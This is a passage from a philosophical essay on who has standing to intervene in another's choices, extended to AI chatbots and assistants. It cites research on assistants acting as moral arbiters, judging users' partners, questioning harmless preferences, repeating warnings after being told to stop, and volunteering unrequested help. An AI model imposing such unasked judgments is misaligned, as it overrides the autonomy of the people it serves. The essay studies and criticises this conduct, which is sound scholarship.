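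The economist Bryan Caplan had objected to Estlund that majorities boss people too. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that some people can be legitimate bosses, but denied that knowing best is enough to make them so. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He may have a point about elections. In private life, however, the expert's rival is the person whose life it is, rather than a majority. The man with the pension savings can say that he is the boss because it is his money and his old age.

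Estlund's own principle doesn't explain why the accountant lacks authority over the man. He and any other reasonable person would probably accept that she knows more about restaurants than he does, but she still can't forbid him to invest.

### Doing better by following orders

Joseph Raz, whose idea of reasons about reasons Herstein borrowed, thinks that knowing better can give a person authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that authority normally rests on the service of helping people conform to the reasons they already have, which means doing what those reasons favour, whatever their motive. One person has authority over another if the second would conform better by following the first's directives than by working things out for himself.

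Raz's model is an arbitrator. Suppose two neighbours ask someone to settle a quarrel about a fence. She considers the reasons on each side, and her decision replaces those reasons. If the neighbours treated her decision as one more point to argue about, they would defeat the purpose of asking her.

Putting one's own judgement aside completely can work better than giving the expert's opinion some extra weight. Suppose the man can predict correctly whether a restaurant will survive in six cases out of ten and the accountant in nine, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of a hundred restaurants, they will disagree on 42, and she will be right on 36 of those. If he overrules her whenever he has a strong feeling about a place, he will usually make his results worse, unless those feelings happen to pick out the other six, where he is right.

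On its own, this argument would give experts a great deal of authority, so Raz limits it to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people want the correct dose of a medicine and don't mind who works it out, but they would want to choose their own husband or wife even if a matchmaker had a better record.

The man's decision involves both kinds of question. He gains nothing by estimating the restaurant's chances himself if the accountant can do it better. But he also has to decide whether a few years of building something with his friend would be worth the risk. It matters that he decides this himself, and the accountant's record gives him no reason to defer on that question.

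The proviso is sensible, but a lot depends on how people apply it. Someone who wants to take over another person's finances will usually think that getting them right matters most. It can also be hard to tell who knows better. Estlund begins his chapter with Mill's remark that the wiser of two people has a claim to more weight, but that it is difficult to find out who is wiser. The man can check the accountant's qualifications, but he has no comparable way to check who is the better judge of how he should spend his retirement.

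Darwall's objection to Raz is more basic. He can grant that the man has an excellent reason to follow the accountant, and even to stop forming his own opinions about restaurant accounts, without accepting that she has the authority to demand this or that the man must answer to her if he refuses. The man might do just as well by following a table of failure rates in a book, and he wouldn't owe the book's author an apology for ignoring it. Nor does he wrong the accountant by foolishly ignoring her, even if he loses everything.

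A defender of Raz could reply that having authority just means being able to give people reasons that replace their own judgement, and that accountability is a separate matter. The dispute would then be partly about what "authority" means. But Darwall's objection is the one that matters for standing, because Raz's argument is about how the man should treat the accountant's instructions. Even if he ought to follow them, she may have had no business giving them.

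An expert's instructions can be binding when the hearer already has a duty to act. Suppose a doctor at a road accident tells a bystander to press on a wound. He already ought to help, and she is the only person there who knows how. If he walks off, he can't excuse himself by saying that he never agreed to take orders from her. Estlund similarly asks whether a refusal to consent might sometimes have no moral effect, just as consent given under threat has none. If so, the bystander may be bound as though he had agreed. But his duty to obey the doctor depends on the injured person's need as well as her knowledge, so she can't order people about on an ordinary day just because she knows more anatomy than they do.

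### What an expert may do unasked

If the man asks the accountant for her opinion, her expertise gives him good reason to take the answer seriously. Herstein suggests that personal achievements or virtue can sometimes also give someone the status to intervene. We feel we must at least consider interventions from mentors, elders and heroes that we would dismiss from anyone else. If a chef the man had admired for thirty years told him to stay out of the trade, he would probably think hard about it.

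However, admiration is a poor guide to knowledge. The chef may understand restaurant finances much less well than the accountant, whom the man has never heard of. A mentor's relationship with the person she advises could also explain her standing by itself. So being excellent at something is probably not enough to make other people's affairs one's business.

Knowledge gives a person a much better reason to speak when someone else is unaware of a danger. Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, others should warn him and let him decide whether to cross. The person who warns him doesn't have to be a friend or have anything to lose.

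Experts notice dangers that other people miss. Suppose a dermatologist on a train sees a cancerous-looking mole on the back of a stranger's neck. She may quietly suggest that he have it checked, and few people would call that meddling. If she told another passenger that he was too fat, she might be equally right about the danger to his health, but he already knows how much he weighs and has no doubt heard this before.

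The dermatologist also needs to know very little about the stranger to warn him about the mole. Nearly everyone wants to avoid dying of skin cancer, so she can easily meet Stohr's demand that helpers be humble about how well they understand others. She would need to know far more about him to say whether he should change jobs.

The dermatologist's qualifications matter less here than what she has seen. A passenger with no training may shout a warning if he sees a woman's scarf caught in the train door. Expertise lets the dermatologist recognise the danger and gives the stranger a reason to believe her. It may also make her silence worse, since nobody else in the carriage is likely to recognise that the mole is dangerous.

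The accountant has a weak case for intervening if all she can tell the man is that small restaurants often fail. He is sixty and has presumably heard this, and she hasn't seen this restaurant's books. But suppose she learns that his friend wants him to join as a partner rather than buy shares in a company. Partners can be personally liable for a business's debts, so he might lose his house as well as his savings, and he may not know this. This case is much more like the unsafe bridge, so she may tell him, although they have never met, and she could offer to look at the agreement. It would be tactful to go through their mutual acquaintance, since he would learn from a stranger's call that people have been discussing his pension.

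If he answers that he knows about the debts and wants to go ahead, her expertise gives her no reason to keep trying.

### Having something to lose

The sister knows little about restaurants, but she may have to support her brother if this one fails. Yaure's version of the business condition requires a stake, whereas for Herstein a meddler may lack a stake or simply be an outsider. Herstein's contrast between France and Scotland on the British monarchy doesn't show which of these matters, because Scotland has a stake in the question and is also part of the United Kingdom.

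We can separate having a stake from belonging. Suppose a French company makes most of its money from tours of British royal palaces. It has a lot at stake, but if it told the British how to choose their head of state, it would seem as out of place as the French government would. A British woman who has settled in Peru and never thinks about the royal family has almost nothing at stake, yet if she joined a campaign about the monarchy, few people would tell her it was none of her business. In this case, belonging seems to count for more than having something to lose.

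A stake can also be the wrong kind to give standing. Suppose the neighbour bets a friend £500 that the man won't go through with his plan. The neighbour now has something to lose, but that doesn't make the plan his business. The man has no reason to protect the neighbour's bet, but he does have a reason to consider his sister, who would lose money because he asked her for help and she found it hard to refuse.

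Even a stake of the right kind doesn't entitle a person to say whatever they like. Yaure observes that if you defraud my friend, I can't demand that you repay me, because I'm not the one you defrauded. Something similar seems true of advice. Suppose the owner of the café opposite fears that the new restaurant will take his customers. He may tell the man that the plan could put the café out of business, and ask him to bear this in mind. But his stake doesn't entitle him to say that the man deserves a quiet retirement, because then he is speaking for the man's good and not for himself. It also gives the man a reason to distrust him if he says this.

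People may take more care over advice when they will suffer if it is bad, which is why investors like to know whether an adviser has put her own money into the fund she recommends. But this only makes advice more trustworthy if both people gain and lose together, as the sister and her brother more or less do. The café owner, however, gains if the man is too timid. Even when two people's interests coincide, that doesn't show it was the adviser's place to give the advice.

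The wife who poured away her husband's whisky has standing to speak for his good because she is married to him. She could talk to him about his liver even if she had plenty of money of her own. Her stake matters when she objects on her own account, for instance because he is spending money she needs.

The sister can use her stake in the same limited way. Before her brother signs, she may tell him that she can't afford to rescue him again. He would probably want to know, since it changes how much he is risking. If she adds that he would be happier with the money in the bank, she is talking about his interests, and her standing to do that has to come from how close they are.

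### When almost everyone is affected

If every effect on other people gave them a stake, hardly anything would be private. If the man loses his savings, taxpayers may have to support him. His friends may find him gloomy, and people on the street may have to walk past an empty restaurant.

Mill considered this objection in *On Liberty*. He admitted that nobody is entirely isolated and that people who harm themselves often harm those around them. But he thought society should step in only when someone breaks a definite duty to others or puts them at definite risk. He argued that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Society can put up with vaguer inconveniences for the sake of freedom. Mill also denied that being offended gives someone a stake in another person's life, because a person offended by someone else's opinion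 has no more claim over it than a thief has over a purse he wants.

Mill's rule covers punishment and compulsion, and would be too strict for ordinary remarks. The man has no duty to avoid competing with the café, but the owner may still share his fears with him. It seems more reasonable to match the intervention to what the intervener has at stake. A person who stands to lose a lot may plead with someone who is free to refuse, but may make a demand only if they have a right, as the wife may if the savings are partly hers. A taxpayer who might lose a fraction of a penny can vote on how the state treats people without pensions, but he shouldn't ring the man to complain.

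### Feeling that it is not one's place

Psychologists have studied the related question of when people feel entitled to act, a feeling they call "psychological standing". *It Is Not My Place!* defines it as a subjective judgement that it would be legitimate to do something. The social psychologists Rebecca Ratner and Dale Miller used the idea in 2001 to explain why people's material interests are more closely related to their actions on public issues than to their opinions about them. According to Ylikoski's *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (2022), Ratner and Miller argue that people often support a cause from which they have nothing to gain, but don't act because they feel it is not their place.

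Miller thinks this reluctance comes from a popular theory that other people are mostly self-interested. For example, people expect that paying blood donors would bring in many more volunteers, but say it would hardly affect their own decision. Ylikoski also describes experiments in which one person decides whether to trust another. Typically 80% to 90% of those trusted honour that trust, but the people deciding expect only 45% to 60% to do so. If everyone assumes that others act from self-interest, a campaigner with no stake looks suspicious or naive, and many people would rather stay at home than look that way.

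Moral conviction seems able to take the place of a stake. Effron and Miller (2012), in *How the moralization of issues grants social legitimacy to act*, report four studies. In the first two, the more closely participants connected a social or political issue with moral values, the more comfortable they felt campaigning on it, and the less it confused them when others did. In the other two, participants thought crime victims were more entitled to claim special privileges if the crime had violated the victims' own moral values. The effects were strongest when people couldn't already point to a material interest. Effron and Miller found no support for the explanation that people simply have stronger opinions about moral issues.

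*It Is Not My Place!* reports four later studies, some correlational and some experimental, on efforts to achieve gender parity at work. Men felt less psychological standing in relation to these efforts, and the paper offers this as one reason they often hesitate to suggest ideas or volunteer. Such efforts work better when men take part, so men's sense that gender parity isn't their business may do some harm.

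There are reasons for caution about the wider theory. Most participants in the studies Miller relies on were American students, and Ylikoski notes that there is little evidence about how far the pattern holds elsewhere. Some related findings also have rival explanations. For example, charities raise more money when they offer a small gift, such as candles, in return for a donation. Miller and his colleagues suggested that the gift lets donors pretend they are just buying something. But other researchers got very similar results by suggesting how much to give, so donors may simply be using the gift to judge what size of donation is appropriate.

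Even if the theory is right, it describes when people feel entitled to act, or seem entitled to others, and they can be mistaken. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Mrs Elton is wrongly certain that Jane Fairfax's future is her business. A shy passer-by who sees a man hitting a child may wrongly feel that it isn't her place to do anything.

Effron and Miller's results also suggest how a meddler might talk himself into intervening. While the neighbour thinks of the restaurant as a bad investment, he may feel it has nothing to do with him. Once he thinks of it as a selfish way to treat a wife, he may feel free to speak, although he has no more to lose than before and has learned nothing new about the couple.

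## Could an AI system have standing of its own?

The neighbour lacks standing because the restaurant isn't his business, but he could gain it if the man befriended him or asked for his opinion. Suppose the man instead describes his plan to a chatbot. Like the neighbour, it mentions the two closures, begs him not to go ahead and calls him selfish. Some philosophers think a chatbot could never have standing of its own to say such things, because it lacks capacities that standing requires.

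### A horse in the senate

van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, start from Darwall's idea that people who make demands of each other must recognise each other's authority. They recall the legend that Caligula wanted to make his horse, Incitatus, a consul. If the senators had treated the horse as a colleague who could make claims on them, they would have been submitting to it, because a horse can't recognise anyone's authority in return. A chatbot is more misleading than a horse, since its output looks like recognition. When a customer wants to speak to a person, for example, a helpdesk chatbot may ask why they don't try the chatbot first. If this means that the customer has to justify the request, then in the view of van der Rijt and colleagues the chatbot is claiming a status it doesn't have.

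Their main conclusion is that users fail in self-respect when they treat a chatbot as an equal. But the argument also implies that a chatbot has no authority to make demands. If the man ignores the chatbot's pleading, he doesn't owe it an explanation, though he might owe his sister one.

The argument is less convincing about advice. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that a chatbot may neutrally list how other people have handled a problem. They object when it recommends something in its own name, because they think taking such advice means treating the chatbot as a person. But even if the chatbot's answers contain the word "I", the man can surely rely on them as he would on a table of failure rates, without granting the chatbot any authority over him.

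Their premise about AI is that chatbots can't respond to moral reasons or form the attitudes that respect requires. They support it with work published between 2019 and 2024, but the systems have improved a great deal since. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) write in *Artificial Persons* that the best systems can now reason well, cooperate reliably and reflect at length on moral questions. If the man explains that the restaurant was his wife's idea, a good chatbot will withdraw the charge of selfishness, which Incitatus could not do. It is much harder to tell whether the chatbot does so because it recognises that the charge was unfair, and better performance won't settle that question.

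### Standing behind one's words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines Adam deciding whether doctors should keep treating his comatose father. If they stop, his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks this is foolish, though it would be sensible to let an app work out a mortgage, since anyone can do that calculation for Adam. Nobody can take over his decision about his father, and if he comes to regret it, he will regret what he did, not what the app recommended.

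Sparrow accepts that anyone can usefully explain an ethical theory, but argues that the most valuable moral advice comes from people whose lives give weight to their words. This is why the same sentence can be profound from one person and banal on a tea towel. A machine's words lack this weight because it has led no life that might show it understands what is at stake, and it has no face or body to show whether it is serious. Sparrow concludes that a machine can advise people only as a book can.

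The claim about faces and bodies is the weakest part of Sparrow's argument. In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, the ethicist Nikolaj Møller points out that readers often judge an author to be wise from the text alone, and that a paralysed veteran with a synthetic voice can still give wise advice. Sparrow could reply that the author and the veteran have both led lives. The premise that an adviser must have led a life is much stronger, since no chatbot has brought up a child or lost its savings.

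Møller also argues that good judgement matters more than moral authority when we decide whose advice to follow. That seems right, but as the accountant's case showed, good judgement doesn't make another person's affairs one's business.

### Promises that nobody has to keep

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) extend the argument to plain statements of fact. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that asserting something commits a person to defending it and acting on it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run, hasn't understood what the words mean. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't assert anything because nobody can hold them responsible for what they produce. A machine's output therefore gives us no reason to believe or do anything unless a human being vouches for it.

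Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, imagines a household assistant that promises to buy its owner a new product as soon as it goes on sale, and then doesn't. A promise creates an obligation to a particular person, but here nobody seems to owe the owner anything. The manufacturer can say that the device works properly and is still learning its owner's habits, and that no engineer could have predicted this mistake. Other philosophers hold that the company speaks through its machine. Löhr thinks this is true when someone orders chocolate from Amazon through Alexa, but not in most conversations. We must then either deny that chatbots speak at all or, as Löhr prefers, broaden our notion of responsibility to include them.

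He may let the manufacturer off too lightly. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this particular broken promise, but it could have predicted that some promises would be broken, and it chose to sell a device that makes promises.

Part of the case against machine assertion is already out of date. Sparrow and Flenady remark in a note that ChatGPT could report that a red thing isn't green, but couldn't stop at a red light. AI systems now do much more than talk, so a system can act in keeping with its words. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which found serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and developed working attacks on them, with almost no human guidance.

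However, an AI system may be able to act without being answerable for what it does. According to the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, current systems have no interests, so losing credibility isn't bad for them. If that is right, the man can correct the chatbot when it misleads him, but he can't really hold it to account. More capable models won't change this unless they also have interests that can be harmed.

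### Taking part in a conversation

In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Jürgen Habermas's work. Habermas thinks that when people try to reach an understanding, each speaker implicitly claims that what they say is true and appropriate, and that they mean it. Listeners can challenge any of these claims because they share a world with the speaker. Monti argues that chatbots have no experience of that world, no social relationships in it and no inner life for their words to express, and that they can't question the guidelines their developers impose on them. Monti concludes that they produce what looks like communication without being partners in it.

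The point about guidelines is the easiest to doubt. A system that can reflect on moral questions can also write a good argument against one of its own rules. Like a bank clerk, it usually can't change the rules it works under, but the clerk can resign and has a life outside the bank from which to judge it.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models don't commit themselves to anything, even though people can judge their output right or wrong. Progress in AI can't easily overturn this claim. A thermometer that reads 22 degrees in a cold room is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake in the way a person would, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models, which produce text by repeatedly drawing the next word or part of a word from a set of probabilities. This includes models that work through a problem in steps before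 they answer. Such a model may generate several solutions and select the most common one, but it doesn't endorse that solution as its own.

Keshet may be right, but a description of how a system works doesn't prove it. One could also describe a human brain as cells that fire when other cells fire, without mentioning commitments.

### Persons who feel nothing

Even if all these arguments succeed against present systems, later ones might be different. Smith and Vickers expect sufficiently sophisticated AI systems to join the moral community that people already belong to. *Artificial Persons* asks what would make a system a person. Its subject is moral status, not standing to intervene. Most writers on the moral status of AI ask whether a system can feel, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use the political philosopher John Rawls's conception of a person, which requires two capacities:

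- **A sense of justice:** being able to understand fair terms of cooperation and to act on them because they are fair.
- **A conception of the good:** being able to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life.

They argue that neither capacity requires feeling, so a system with no experiences could in principle be a person and a "self-authenticating source of valid claims". They don't think any current system qualifies. A language model on its own probably never will, because a person needs memory and commitments that last. They expect artificial persons only if developers set out to build them.

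A system with a sense of justice could recognise other people's claims and hold itself to them, so it would have much of what van der Rijt and colleagues find missing in chatbots. It might then have claims of its own, such as a claim that people keep their agreements with it. But that wouldn't make the man's pension its business, since the neighbour has both of Rawls's capacities and is still meddling.

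### A robot that objects

In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) think that a robot should sometimes rebuke people even if it isn't a person. In the Confucian ethics they draw on, people's duties depend on their roles, and a good friend speaks up when you are about to do wrong. They argue that a robot should do the same for the people it works with, even if that means being less polite.

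They also have some evidence that a robot can do harm by not objecting. In earlier studies by members of the group, participants imagined or watched someone order a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room that contained two. The robot only asked which one. Afterwards, participants were more inclined to think destroying a computer would be permissible.

Zhu and colleagues say that a robot's rebuke should come before the wrong, not after it, and that the robot should expect it to help the person reflect. They also say that a robot has stronger duties to its teammates than to strangers. To judge all this, the robot must be able to model what people think and respond to what they feel. Current systems are probably better at this than the robots of 2020. Teammates must also see the robot as an agent, and Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which people do. But people can mistakenly see a robot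 as entitled to rebuke them, just as they can be mistaken about their own standing.

The experiments also support a response milder than a rebuke. A robot that said "I won't destroy a computer" would no longer seem to approve of the order. It would need standing in a teammate's life to add that the teammate ought to be ashamed, but not to refuse, because in refusing it speaks only about its own part in the plan.

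The Confucian argument also doesn't show that a robot would have this standing by itself. Zhu and colleagues mainly argue that a robot's rebukes would help people become better, which is a reason to build robots that rebuke people. Friends have standing to rebuke each other partly because each accepts the other's rebukes. People give a robot its role, so any standing that comes with the role comes from them.

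### Nothing to be hypocritical about

The man can't accuse the chatbot, as he can his cousin, of having been reckless with its own savings, because it has never had any.

An AI system can also fall short by doing what it criticizes in others. Suppose an assistant scolds a student for inventing a reference and then invents one itself. The student would feel like saying "look who's talking". If the assistant regularly faults others but never itself, its outputs fit Fritz and Miller's definition of a hypocrite. But it is a hypocrite only if it really blames anyone, and Keshet would deny that it does. Isserow and Klein's account applies more easily because it concerns moral authority rather than blame. On that account, the assistant's lecture on honesty would lose whatever authority it had seemed to have.

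Even a clean record may not help the chatbot much, because on Todd's earlier account blamers must care about the values at stake. If so, a chatbot that cares about nothing has no more standing to call the man selfish than Samuel, the would-be thief, has to blame a shoplifter.

Even a chatbot that did care would gain little by avoiding the charge of hypocrisy. People can lose standing through hypocrisy, but avoiding it doesn't give them standing they never had, as the case of the prudent neighbour shows.

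The cousin's losses expose him to the reply "you did the same", but they also give his warning weight. The chatbot has no life of its own, so it is safe from that reply, but its warning lacks the weight that comes from experience. Sparrow thinks it can't stand behind its words for the same reason. Although it can summarise what hundreds of people have written about going into business with friends, which may be better evidence than one failed bar, it can't truthfully say that it remembers what it was like.

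### Pointing out and urging

None of these arguments makes the two closures irrelevant. Herstein's distinction between directives and reminders of existing reasons suggests that an AI system without standing might point out reasons but would have no authority to urge or demand anything. The man could disregard the chatbot's begging completely, but he would be unwise to disregard the closures. Herstein's examples are about people, so this extends his view and needs testing.

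Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, give it some support. They distinguish between taking someone's word for something and coming to see it for oneself because of what someone said. In their example, two colleagues, Sonja and Rahij, have a running joke that each has made a mess of the statistics in their latest paper. One day Sonja hears the joke and realises that she really has made a mistake. She has learned something from Rahij, although he didn't mean what he said. Landes and colleagues argue that people can likewise learn moral truths from an AI system that neither believes nor means its output.

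This seems compatible with Sparrow and Flenady's claim that a machine's outputs alone give us no reason to believe anything. They allow that people can learn from a reliable instrument, or from a parrot that squawks whenever it sees something red, as long as the people take responsibility for the conclusions they draw. If the chatbot names the two restaurants, the man can look them up and no longer has to depend on it. But if it replies only that he shouldn't invest, he has nothing to check, so he would need evidence that its predictions are usually right, or someone willing to vouch for them. The accountant's "I wouldn't" could be enough for someone who trusts her, and she would have to answer for it.

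A more serious difficulty is that pointing out reasons can itself be intrusive. In Tsai's example, Claire could object to her father's statistics even though he gave her only reasons. If a chatbot had presented the same statistics unasked, perhaps she couldn't complain that it distrusted her, as she could about her father. She might still make that complaint about its developers if they designed it to step in because they expected users to decide badly. The chatbot would also interrupt her own thinking just as her father did.

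Monti describes a less obvious kind of intrusion. People work out what they want partly by talking about it, and a chatbot's choice of words can change how they understand their own wishes. Suppose the man wants to build something with his friend before he is too old, and the chatbot keeps discussing his "retirement security". It makes no demands, and everything in its answers may be true, but he may gradually come to see his plan as just a bad investment. A friend who talked like this might come to see the plan differently after listening to him. Monti thinks a chatbot can't reflect on its values in this way, and that those values depend largely on its developers and training data.

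So the inference holds only in a narrower form. A system needs no authority over the man to give him reasons when he asks for them, but it doesn't follow that it may raise them whenever they are relevant. It can also pressure him without pleading or giving orders, by choosing only the facts that count against his plan or by repeating them. If he tells it to drop the subject and it mentions the closures again in its next answer, he can fairly object, even though they are still relevant.

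## What could entitle an AI assistant to speak up unasked?

The man might ask an AI assistant to format a letter telling his pension provider to send his savings to his friend's restaurant, without asking what it thinks of the restaurant. A general-purpose assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, which other people are using at the same moment for recipes, homework and marital arguments, could work out from the letter roughly what he is about to do. Even if such a system has no authority of its own, the company that built it has to decide whether it should comment.

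The sister could appeal to her relationship with the man and to what she might lose. The accountant could appeal to her expertise, and anyone the man consulted could appeal to his invitation. An assistant might claim any of these grounds, or try to derive its standing from the user or the company.

### A friend to everyone

Sounding like a friend doesn't give an assistant a friend's standing, even if people want a friend's frankness from it. On Duncan's account, the assistant would need a relationship with the man that made his savings a proper thing for it to care about. The man has shared a letter with it, but he wouldn't think that made them friends.

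Some users feel close to an assistant, or even subject to it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a small number of users who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. If anything, this is a reason for the assistant to say less, since people who defer to it this much can't easily set its advice aside.

### What a request covers

The man did ask the assistant for help with his letter. Like the colleague whom a woman asked to look over her letter about a transfer, the assistant may do whatever helps his letter work, such as pointing out that he has left out his account number or put the wrong date. His request doesn't cover his retirement itself, although the letter is about it.

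Some researchers want assistants to consider what users need as well as what they ask for. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, observe that a student may have ChatGPT do her homework when she needs to learn the subject. Their system, Dawn, watches what people do on their computers, infers why they do it, and proposes actions, such as setting aside study time in the student's calendar. Twelve people let it observe them for at least four days and then rated its proposals. They judged that proposals based on these inferences met their underlying needs better than the alternatives and were just as useful in the short run.

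Those twelve people knew what the system was for, so they had invited this kind of help, unlike someone who only wants a table tidied up. As an example of a deep insight, Zhao and colleagues say that a woman called Amy prefers a certain writing program because it makes her feel like a "serious" academic. Even if that is true, Amy may not want to hear it from her software. Mrs Elton also thought she knew what Jane Fairfax needed. An assistant could use such a guess more modestly by asking the student whether she would like hints or the full answer.

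Waiting for a request can also leave people without useful help. *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), a report on AI tutoring from the Technical University of Munich, notes that many learners make little use of the help available and don't know when it would be useful. People who sign up for a tutor have given it something like a coach's role in their studies, so it may offer hints about algebra unasked, but the man hasn't given any assistant that role in his finances.

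### When users want a verdict

Many users ask an AI assistant to judge their lives. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, had AI models rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of these, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Severe cases were rare. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a user systematically handing over moral judgement to Claude.

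In the conversations where that risk was moderate or severe, Claude often acted as what the researchers call a moral arbiter. It described users' partners as "toxic" or "narcissistic", said who was in the right, and told users to leave. Nearly all of these users had asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few pushed back when they got one.

A user who asks an assistant whether he is in the wrong can hardly complain of meddling when it tells him, but his partner might. Snedegar gives a similar example, in which a person in a restaurant invites a stranger at the next table to criticise their partner. The user can invite comment on his own conduct, but he can't give the assistant standing to judge his partner's character, and it has heard only his side. It would do better to say what would be wrong with her behaviour if his description of it is accurate.

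The study doesn't show that all these verdicts were harmful. It classes a conversation as having no risk when the assistant helps users clarify their own values without imposing a judgement. A frank friend would often fail that test, and so would anyone who told a woman plainly that her husband's violence was wrong. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm and found no confirmed case in which a user had adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own, though they point out that users who had done so might never notice or might not come back to say so.

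In about 0.018% of conversations, there was confirmation that people had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, such as by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. Some came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". People can get exactly the help they asked for and still feel afterwards that someone else has taken over part of their lives.

### Knowing facts and knowing what matters

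An assistant probably knows more about partnership law than the sister, the neighbour and the cousin put together. As with the dermatologist on the train, this knowledge matters mainly because it lets the assistant recognise a danger the other person may have missed. It doesn't mean the assistant knows what he should do with his life. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* describes a 2025 study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people each talked with a version of ChatGPT for 20 minutes. The results suggested that following an AI system's advice usually doesn't improve people's wellbeing.

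A good assistant would therefore be readier to correct a user's facts than his values. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support people's control over their own lives. They used one AI model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each kind, and another to score the replies out of 100. Three of the tests bear on speaking up:

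- **Correcting misinformation:** the user sends a paragraph that contains one false statement and doesn't ask for anything. The average score was 39.6. Replies typically didn't repeat the mistake, but didn't mention it either.
- **Respecting unusual values:** the user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and faces a choice between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. Models scored well if they accepted the user's priorities. The average was 42.1, with Meta's models highest at 56.2 and Anthropic's lowest at 25.1.
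- **Leaving important decisions to the user:** the user asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer. The average was 39.2. Anthropic's models scored highest at 59.5, followed by Google's at 42.5, Meta's at 30.3, OpenAI's at 26.1 and xAI's at 17.8. A typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway.

The third test is weak evidence about meddling because the user begs for a decision, so a model that recommends something isn't intruding, even if it is unwise. The other two results are more worrying. The models often kept quiet about a factual mistake, even though they had the best case for speaking up there. They often questioned a harmless preference, which was the hardest intervention to justify. The results also show that one company's assistants can be good at leaving decisions to people but bad at accepting the values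 behind those decisions.

Still, the preferences in the second test were very strange. If a friend turned down a well-paid job because the employer's name wasn't a palindrome, most of us would say something. The man's wish to build something with his friend before he is too old is much more ordinary, so the test can't show how a model would treat it. Newer models have also replaced the latest ones that Sturgeon and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.

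### Trusted less, followed anyway

People seem reluctant to accept AI systems as moral advisers. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read about dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group hiding in a cellar. They then read advice that was identical except that it came from either a human expert or an AI system. They trusted the AI system less, were less willing to rely on it in future, and blamed people more for following its advice. Those who agreed with the human adviser tended to expect to agree again, but participants seemed to treat good advice from an AI system as a fluke.

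An older experiment suggests this isn't mainly about competence. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, asked 555 people to imagine a repairman in a coal mine who can save four miners by diverting a train towards a fifth. He asks his assistant, either a person or a robot, what to do. Participants rated the robot about as capable and reliable as the person, but less ethical and sincere. Of the 370 people who read about a robot, 38.9% said it made no sense to blame one, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The rest blamed the robot more than other participants blamed the human assistant.

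These findings fit the view that an adviser needs more than knowledge, but they concern trust and blame rather than the right to speak. A man might distrust his wife's judgement about restaurants, for example, even though she has every right to offer it. Also, people in both experiments were judging advice that somebody had wanted.

Distrust doesn't prevent influence either. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than an AI system, yet tended to move their moral judgements towards the AI system's advice. So the man can't protect himself from an unwanted opinion simply by distrusting its source. An assistant that volunteers its opinion may change the mind of someone who would never have consulted it.

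### Help that nobody asked for

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, compared requested and unrequested help. In their first experiment, 761 working adults in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help, and others imagined receiving a message that began "Hey, let me help you with this." The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated how much the helper threatened their self-image, for instance by making them question their competence, and how willing they would be to accept the help.

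| Helper | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| ChatGPT, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Participants found unrequested help more threatening than requested help, whether it came from ChatGPT or a colleague. The small difference between the two when nobody had asked could easily be chance, so being a machine didn't make the assistant's intrusion less unwelcome. When participants had asked for help, they found the colleague less threatening than ChatGPT. Harari and Amir suggest this is because people expect to return a colleague's favours but can't return an AI system's.

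In the second experiment, which tested 571 people's responses to an imaginary assistant built into PowerPoint, offering help first made no reliable difference to threat scores compared with going ahead unasked. The score was 2.47 when the assistant waited for a request, 2.93 when it offered to work on some ideas, and 2.84 when it produced a draft without being asked.

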